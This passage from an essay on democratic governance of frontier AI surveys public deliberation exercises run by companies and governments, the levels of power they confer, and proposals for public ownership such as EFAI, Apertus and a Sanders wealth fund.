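The public's model was for research only. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with advice from outside experts and the model itself. The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the team did not consult the public, although the 2023 experiment had shown that this was possible. In 2025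 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but did not ask them to choose the rules.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI began by paying other people to design the process. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, launched in 2023, gave $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams tested methods ranging from deliberative polls to having communities probe models for faults, so there was no single group of participants or common question. OpenAI was free to ignore the resulting prototypes. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with so many users could have done.

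OpenAI later ran its own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

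Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. This went further than Anthropic's experiment, because the Model Spec applies to products that hundreds of millions of people use. But OpenAI chose the prompts and did not check the final proposals with participants. It also said it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

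Meta used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then retake the survey. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024, it held forums that each had more than 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long companies should keep their data. Participants could change their minds after hearing other people's arguments, which Polis hardly allows, but Meta treated the results as advice.

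In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which worked with Meta on citizens' forums, calls the guidelines a reminder that small groups still make these rules behind closed doors. A citizens' forum seems very unlikely to have approved the passage, but Meta had no obligation to consult one.

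### Governments, universities and campaigners

Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations on how the EU should deal with AI. Governments and the European Parliament had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the EU's main law on AI.

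In 2025 EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center obtained 7,000 randomly selected addresses from the national statistics office. Forty citizens took part, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* summarises the 20 resulting proposals, which centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The university offers them to policymakers as a "compass". The university's independence makes the exercise more credible than one run by a company, but it has no power to carry out any of the proposals.

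In May 2026 Governor Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online public discussion programme, to every resident. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted them to "open up their black box". People did raise release decisions and corporate secrecy when the question was broad enough.

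An open invitation tends to attract people who already care about the subject, so the Californian results may not represent the state. Governor Newsom's office said the results would help guide policy, which commits it to very little. Newsom had signed SB 813, the law on voluntary independent assessments, a month before the report came out.

Taiwan has the clearest example of an assembly that preceded a law. In March 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who replied met online to discuss scam advertisements, many of them made with AI. They favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for fraud. Parliament passed a law with such provisions that July. The ministry that convened the assembly could draft legislation and wanted to act. Almost nobody defends scammers, so a similar assembly on frontier AI would face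 much stronger opposition.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What the organiser did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults, roughly representative | Rules for a chatbot | Trained a research model; later used one clause in a released model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Different for each of ten teams | Ways to gather public views on AI's behaviour | Collected prototypes |
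| Meta's AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each, from several countries | Chatbots' behaviour | Treated it as advice |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | How the EU should deal with AI | Passed on recommendations |
| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | About 450, from random text messages | AI-made scam advertisements | Drafted a law, which parliament passed |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best | Changed some of its rules |
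| EPFL assembly, 2025 | 40 citizens chosen at random | Responsible governance of AI | Published 20 proposals |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident | Priorities for AI policy | Published a report to guide policy |

Campaigners and some politicians want more assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee included one on AI policy and ethics among its 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* called for a permanent British one. That proposal came from a meeting of people with a professional or organisational interest in AI, not a randomly selected group. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for community assemblies and a global assembly to feed into the UN's work on AI.

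### Who sets the question

DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that the companies running these exercises set the agenda and often leave out key questions, that the results do not bind them, and that the methods fall short of what organisers of citizens' assemblies normally expect. DemNext, which promotes such assemblies, objects especially to narrow samples, online-only formats and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. These exercises would be somewhere in the middle of Arnstein's ladder, where people can give their views but those in power do not have to act on them.

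The Odyssean Institute goes further and compares OpenAI's programme to market research. Some evidence suggests that companies generally think about participation this way. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from public bodies and charities, which recommended involving outsiders to share power and anticipate risks, among other reasons. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. In practice, companies mainly involved outsiders to please customers or comply with rules. Most of the 130 came from an online research panel, so the survey may not describe frontier companies very well.

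Another criticism, made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, is that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too heavily on random selection and deliberation. The paper also notes that AI companies fund some of this research. A company may find it easier to support research on small, temporary assemblies than on unions or mass movements, which could put lasting pressure on the company.

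None of the companies asked participants in these exercises whether to train or release a particular model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise left out organisational and governance decisions, and worry that it could distract people from those decisions. Bachmann and colleagues warn that even where the public has a say, developers could override it with technical arguments. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, should decide how much weight to give each group's views.

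Companies can fairly answer that a thousand people with a few hours to spare cannot judge whether a model would help somebody make a bioweapon. Specialists have to run that test, and publishing the details might be dangerous. But the public could still decide how much risk is acceptable. Ovadya and colleagues list safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions the public might reasonably make. They think the case for involving the public is strongest where a decision burdens other people who cannot easily opt out, and enough is at stake to justify the expense.

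### Democracy levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of six named levels, L0 to L5, for how much power an organisation has given up. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which a human driver gradually hands over control. The right-hand column below applies their definitions to the safety tests a model must pass before release.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
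|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets the tests |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, and the company interprets it |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | An assembly writes rules that apply unless the company vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the rules if they are legal and feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | An assembly with binding powers meets whenever the company plans a much more capable model |
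| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums have been rated L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 fairly easily by publishing, before anyone voted, its criteria for editing or rejecting the public's principles. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also looks like L1, since its reviewers could reject a proposal without following criteria they had published beforehand. By the same definitions, the Belgian, Swiss and Californian exercises rank no higher than L1.

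A higher level is not always better, because making the result of a poor process binding commits everyone to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues want organisations to judge separately whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether anyone could manipulate the process. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, is at L4 for its rulings on individual posts because they bind Meta, but the company did not design it to represent the public.

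Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies should share power with citizens rather than leave the matter to government regulation, because companies have better information and can act faster, and governments are not always very democratic themselves. They also argue that sharing power could hurt a company less than losing public trust or being forced to reorganise. That argument may persuade a company to hand over decisions about a chatbot's manners, but it is less likely to work for a release worth billions of dollars, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar.

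### What a binding mandate would need

A company can call a vote binding but set conditions that are almost never met. In 2009, more than a decade before Meta's forums, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies, and the result bound the company if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 Facebook proposed abolishing the votes. About 670,000 people voted and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals, but by then 30% meant some 300 million users, so Facebook went ahead.

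Governments also break promises to assemblies. President Macron told 150 French citizens chosen by lot that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", then rejected three and let ministers and parliament weaken many others. Ireland has a better safeguard, because changing its constitution requires a referendum, so all voters, including those who disagree with an assembly, make the final decision. An assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work.

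An AI company could offer something similar by contract or in its charter, but whoever controls the company could try to undo it later. A law would be harder to escape. It could, for example, require developers to adopt an assembly's risk limits unless a regulator explained publicly why they were unworkable. That would be L2 with the veto held by a regulator outside the company.

Landemore and two colleagues proposed in Fortune (2023) that a global assembly agree on the boundaries of AI while local assemblies work out specific policies. She now suggests three stages, since there may not be time to do everything at once. Companies would first use chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, assemblies in every country, ideally with referendums, would lead up to a global assembly.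 The result would have moral rather than legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The first stage would be quick, but AI companies would be using their own models to summarise what people think of them. Landemore accepts that models can have narrower values than the people they serve and that some people would be left out. She points out that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. Even so, people would have little reason to trust the summaries unless the company let outsiders check them against the original answers.

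In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, apply the idea to the race between companies. They think the race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but settle for a hare if they doubt the others will stay. On this view, companies and governments would all prefer to slow down if they trusted one another to do it. For that, they need a way to check that the others are slowing down and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators that the companies bring in could not reassure a foreign government, so Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states.

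Such an assembly might make a slowdown easier to defend to voters in several countries. But it could not inspect data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia without permission, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to accept its verdict. If either government prefers winning the race to a joint slowdown, better assurances will not change that.

Assemblies also take months to organise, so they are unsuited to emergencies. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests using them to set limits on what officials may do before an emergency, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. No assembly could have met in time to tell OpenAI what to do in the week of the Hugging Face hack, but one could have decided a year earlier which kinds of incident should stop training and who would have to agree before it started again.

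## Would public ownership give the public more control?

The owners of an AI company can ignore a citizens' assembly, so some politicians and campaigners want the public to become an owner. Their proposals range from lending researchers computing time to nationalizing entire frontier companies.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Budget | Who chooses the managers | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
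| CalCompute | State of California | None known | Undecided | Plan due in January 2027 |
| National AI Research Resource | US National Science Foundation | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | Two university computing centres | Pilot since 2024 |
| Apertus | Swiss federal universities | 20 million francs and over 10 million GPU hours for the wider programme | The universities | In use; version 1.5 came out in July |
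| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Seven countries and the European Commission | Over €1 billion, plus 100 million GPU hours a year | Probably the member states | Launched on 2 December |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund | Senator Bernie Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies | The president and the Senate | A bill |
| Nationalisation | No leading sponsor | Over $2 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic | Presumably the president | An idea |

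### Computers for researchers

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, creates a group of 14 people to plan it. The secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, would choose eight. Legislative leaders would choose the other six, three union representatives and three people from groups such as consumer advocates. But this part of the law has no effect until the legislature funds it.

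It had not done so, and the 14 seats were empty, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The coalition's volunteers decided to write a plan themselves. Their funding appeal, under the name CalCompute, asks for about $13,700. That includes $3,700 for language models, presumably from the kind of company they want an alternative to.

The National AI Research Resource is further along. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot has connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models. But the National Science Foundation, which runs it, works with more than 25 private partners, so part of this public resource depends on what companies choose to lend. The resource could help university researchers check the companies' safety claims, but it doesn't give anyone a say over a frontier model.

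### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They published the model, its code and its training data. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, also contributed (Swisscom, 2025). EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* is the source for the budget figure in the table above.

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A Basel news site uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). These users have a kind of control that ChatGPT's customers lack, because they can inspect the model, change it and keep their copy whatever its makers do next.

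A critic quoted by SwissCommunity called the first version of Apertus a "modern art performance" that had cost ten million francs. An engineer at a company that uses the model estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The developers reply that they never meant to compete with frontier models. Apertus can make a Swiss office less dependent on OpenAI, but it gives Swiss citizens no influence over what OpenAI builds.

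### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford such a laboratory alone. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a similar body with a budget of €35 billion over three years. Its main task would be to make AI trustworthy, which the think tank does not want to leave to foreign companies that answer to shareholders.

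The European Commission has used the comparison more loosely. It cited CERN as the inspiration for its AI gigafactories, which would each hold around 100,000 advanced chips (AIwire (2025)), but it also calls them "private-led". The public contribution is €10 billion for seven sites, with winners expected in early 2027, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The title of a Science Business article, *The European Commission is playing with words*, sums up one objection.

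EFAI resembles CERN more closely, since it will be a non-profit laboratory that practises open science with the support of several governments. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as its founders. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, so they are supplying most of the initial cash. The plan includes a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form in which member states must hold most of the votes however much private partners pay.

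The laboratory was due to launch in late March, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. It launched eight months later and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### What the frontier costs

According to Zinner, Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing. EFAI's budget is tiny by comparison. If it spreads €1 billion over five years, it will have about $230 million a year, at $1.15 to the euro. Its 100 million GPU hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running constantly (100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours), roughly a ninth of the number planned for one gigafactory. At an assumed $2.50 each, those GPU hours are worth another $250 million a year.

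| | Approximate yearly value | Compared with Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments | $70.7 billion | 100% |
| CERN for AI, as proposed | $13.4 billion (€35 billion ÷ 3) | 19% |
| EFAI | $0.5 billion | 0.7% |
| Swiss AI Initiative, if it spent everything in one year | $0.05 billion | 0.07% |

Even if computing cost twice as much per hour, EFAI would have only about 1% of what Anthropic must pay. Alphabet is bigger still. In February 2026, it forecast that it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, largely in AI and cloud computing.

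The comparison is somewhat unfair to public laboratories, because Anthropic's payments also cover running Claude for its customers. EFAI could train a strong model for less, or find a cheaper method, and its founders want it to look beyond large language models. But on these budgets EFAI and Apertus probably can't reach the frontier, though they can offer an alternative to it. A laboratory with €35 billion might get close. Public shareholdings and nationalisation would avoid this problem by giving the public part or all of a company already at the frontier.

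### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Any AI company that sells more than $200 million a year would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its stock. A seven-member commission would use the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them.

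Owning half of a company's stock would not always give the public half of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would keep its 50.1% of the votes, so half of the ordinary shares would carry about 25%. At OpenAI, the charity would still appoint the directors. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, the bill would override company rules on issuing new shares. Congress would also have to override these privileges to give the public an equal say.

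The fund would have more effect at Meta. If Meta doubled its share count by issuing new shares to the fund with one vote each, Mark Zuckerberg's voting power would fall from about 61% to 42%, and the fund would have 31%. Other shareholders, including the fund, could then outvote him for the first time.

Sanders also promises payments to the public. A 5% yearly payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American, Newsday reports. But many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, which would reduce its voting power.

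The payout would also give voters a reason to want the companies to keep growing. If a pause cut the fund's value by a fifth, each person would lose about $200 a year. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive never to let these companies fail. Norway's experience suggests this worry is realistic. In November 2025 its parliament suspended ethical exclusions from the national wealth fund, after the government warned that the exclusions might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

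*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that such critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Congress could also reduce the conflict of interest by leaving safety rules to a separate regulator, such as the federal AI department proposed in Sanders's later bill.

Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of a company's stock breaches the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls the measure a tax, so the courts would probably have to decide.

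The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though Roll Call (2026) found support for sharing AI profits in both parties and within the industry. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to have equity, but not 50%. President Trump also spoke of a "partnership with the American public".

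The Trump administration's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that a government can own part of a company and gain little control over it. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A small public stake in an AI company on those terms would give Americans some of its profits but no real control over its decisions.

### Nationalisation

A government that bought every share in an AI company could choose the directors and order them to stop training models. But OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at its March 2026 funding round, and Anthropic about $1.4 trillion at its listing price. Buying both would cost nearly a third of what the US government spends in a year.

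The official proposal closest to public ownership came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence. The proposal was not meant to give citizens a say. Most members of Congress did not know about the original project while it was under way. A state-owned laboratory run the same way would have public money and public managers, but the public would have almost no control over it.

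The strongest argument for nationalisation is that one owner could end the race between American companies, none of which will stop alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 provides the strongest argument against it. Because the government did not own Anthropic, the company could rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it lost its contracts as a result. Congress could write the same limits into law, as CERN's founders did with military work, but a later Congress could repeal them, and the officials who wanted those uses would be running the company.

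### Does public money bring public control?

A minister's accountability to parliament is a weak form of democratic control if voters cannot find out what the minister decided. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) argues that the EU now makes many of its most important decisions about AI through funding plans and partnerships, which are much harder to scrutinise than legislation. Campaigners could read each draft of the AI Act and lobby their representatives about it, but they get no comparable chance when officials choose which company receives a supercomputer.

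Public money often goes to private companies anyway. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered a winner up to 2.5% of Europe's shared public supercomputing for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). A group led by the Italian company Domyn won, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The public should at least get an open model. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, compares itself to a "government-backed VC" (venture capital fund) in *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*. It offers teams up to €25 million each and will help up to three of them raise as much as €1 billion. If that €1 billion comes from ordinary investors, the public will have paid to create more companies that answer to those investors.

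EFAI's owners will be more accountable than that, but only indirectly. A Dutch voter can help to replace only one of the seven governments that will own it. The researchers will also want independence from all seven, understandably, because ministers tend to be poor judges of experiments. The Centre for Future Generations based its design for a CERN for AI on ARPA, the American research agency known for giving its programme managers a lot of freedom. That freedom may well produce better science, but it moves decisions further from voters.

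California's planning group has the best claim to represent people outside government and science, because unions and public interest groups would hold six of the 14 seats. The secretary's eight appointees could still outvote them, and the group would dissolve after delivering its report.

### One more competitor

Public laboratories could also make the AI race worse. SPRIND wants Europe to be a "counterweight" to the United States and China, and the EU asked in its challenge for a model that would outperform the best existing ones. Governments competing for prestige or security may be no more willing to slow down than companies competing for revenue.

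Supporters can reply that a laboratory without investors could do safety research that earns no money, and could stop a project without losing customers. It would also train people who understand frontier AI but do not work for the AI companies. Governments badly need such people to check what the companies tell them. This argument is stronger for a laboratory like EFAI, which mostly does research, than for one that has promised to beat OpenAI.

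Apertus is open, so anyone can check how it works. But if an open public model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, its makers could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. A public laboratory at the frontier would therefore probably have to keep some of its work secret, which would make it harder for citizens to supervise.

The delays are a setback for anyone who hopes Europe will catch up, but people who think AI is moving too fast may mind them less.

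### Cooperatives and data trusts

A cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each however much they invest. READ-COOP, a European cooperative of archives, universities and others, runs Transkribus, an AI service that reads old handwriting. In a data trust, people let trustees manage their data and bargain over who may use it. A trust of writers might refuse to let an AI company train on their books unless the company accepted outside testing. But the company could train on other books, and may already have used theirs.

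None of these ownership models has governed a frontier-scale system. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* recommends open deliberation but proposes no way for people to own AI collectively. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a more practical step, a shared service for using the Apertus model, but the Swiss universities still decide how to train the model.

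Cost alone would not rule out a frontier cooperative. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and about $71 from each would cover Anthropic's payments for a year. But nobody has come close to organising a billion people to pay for a model together, and many of them could not spare $71.
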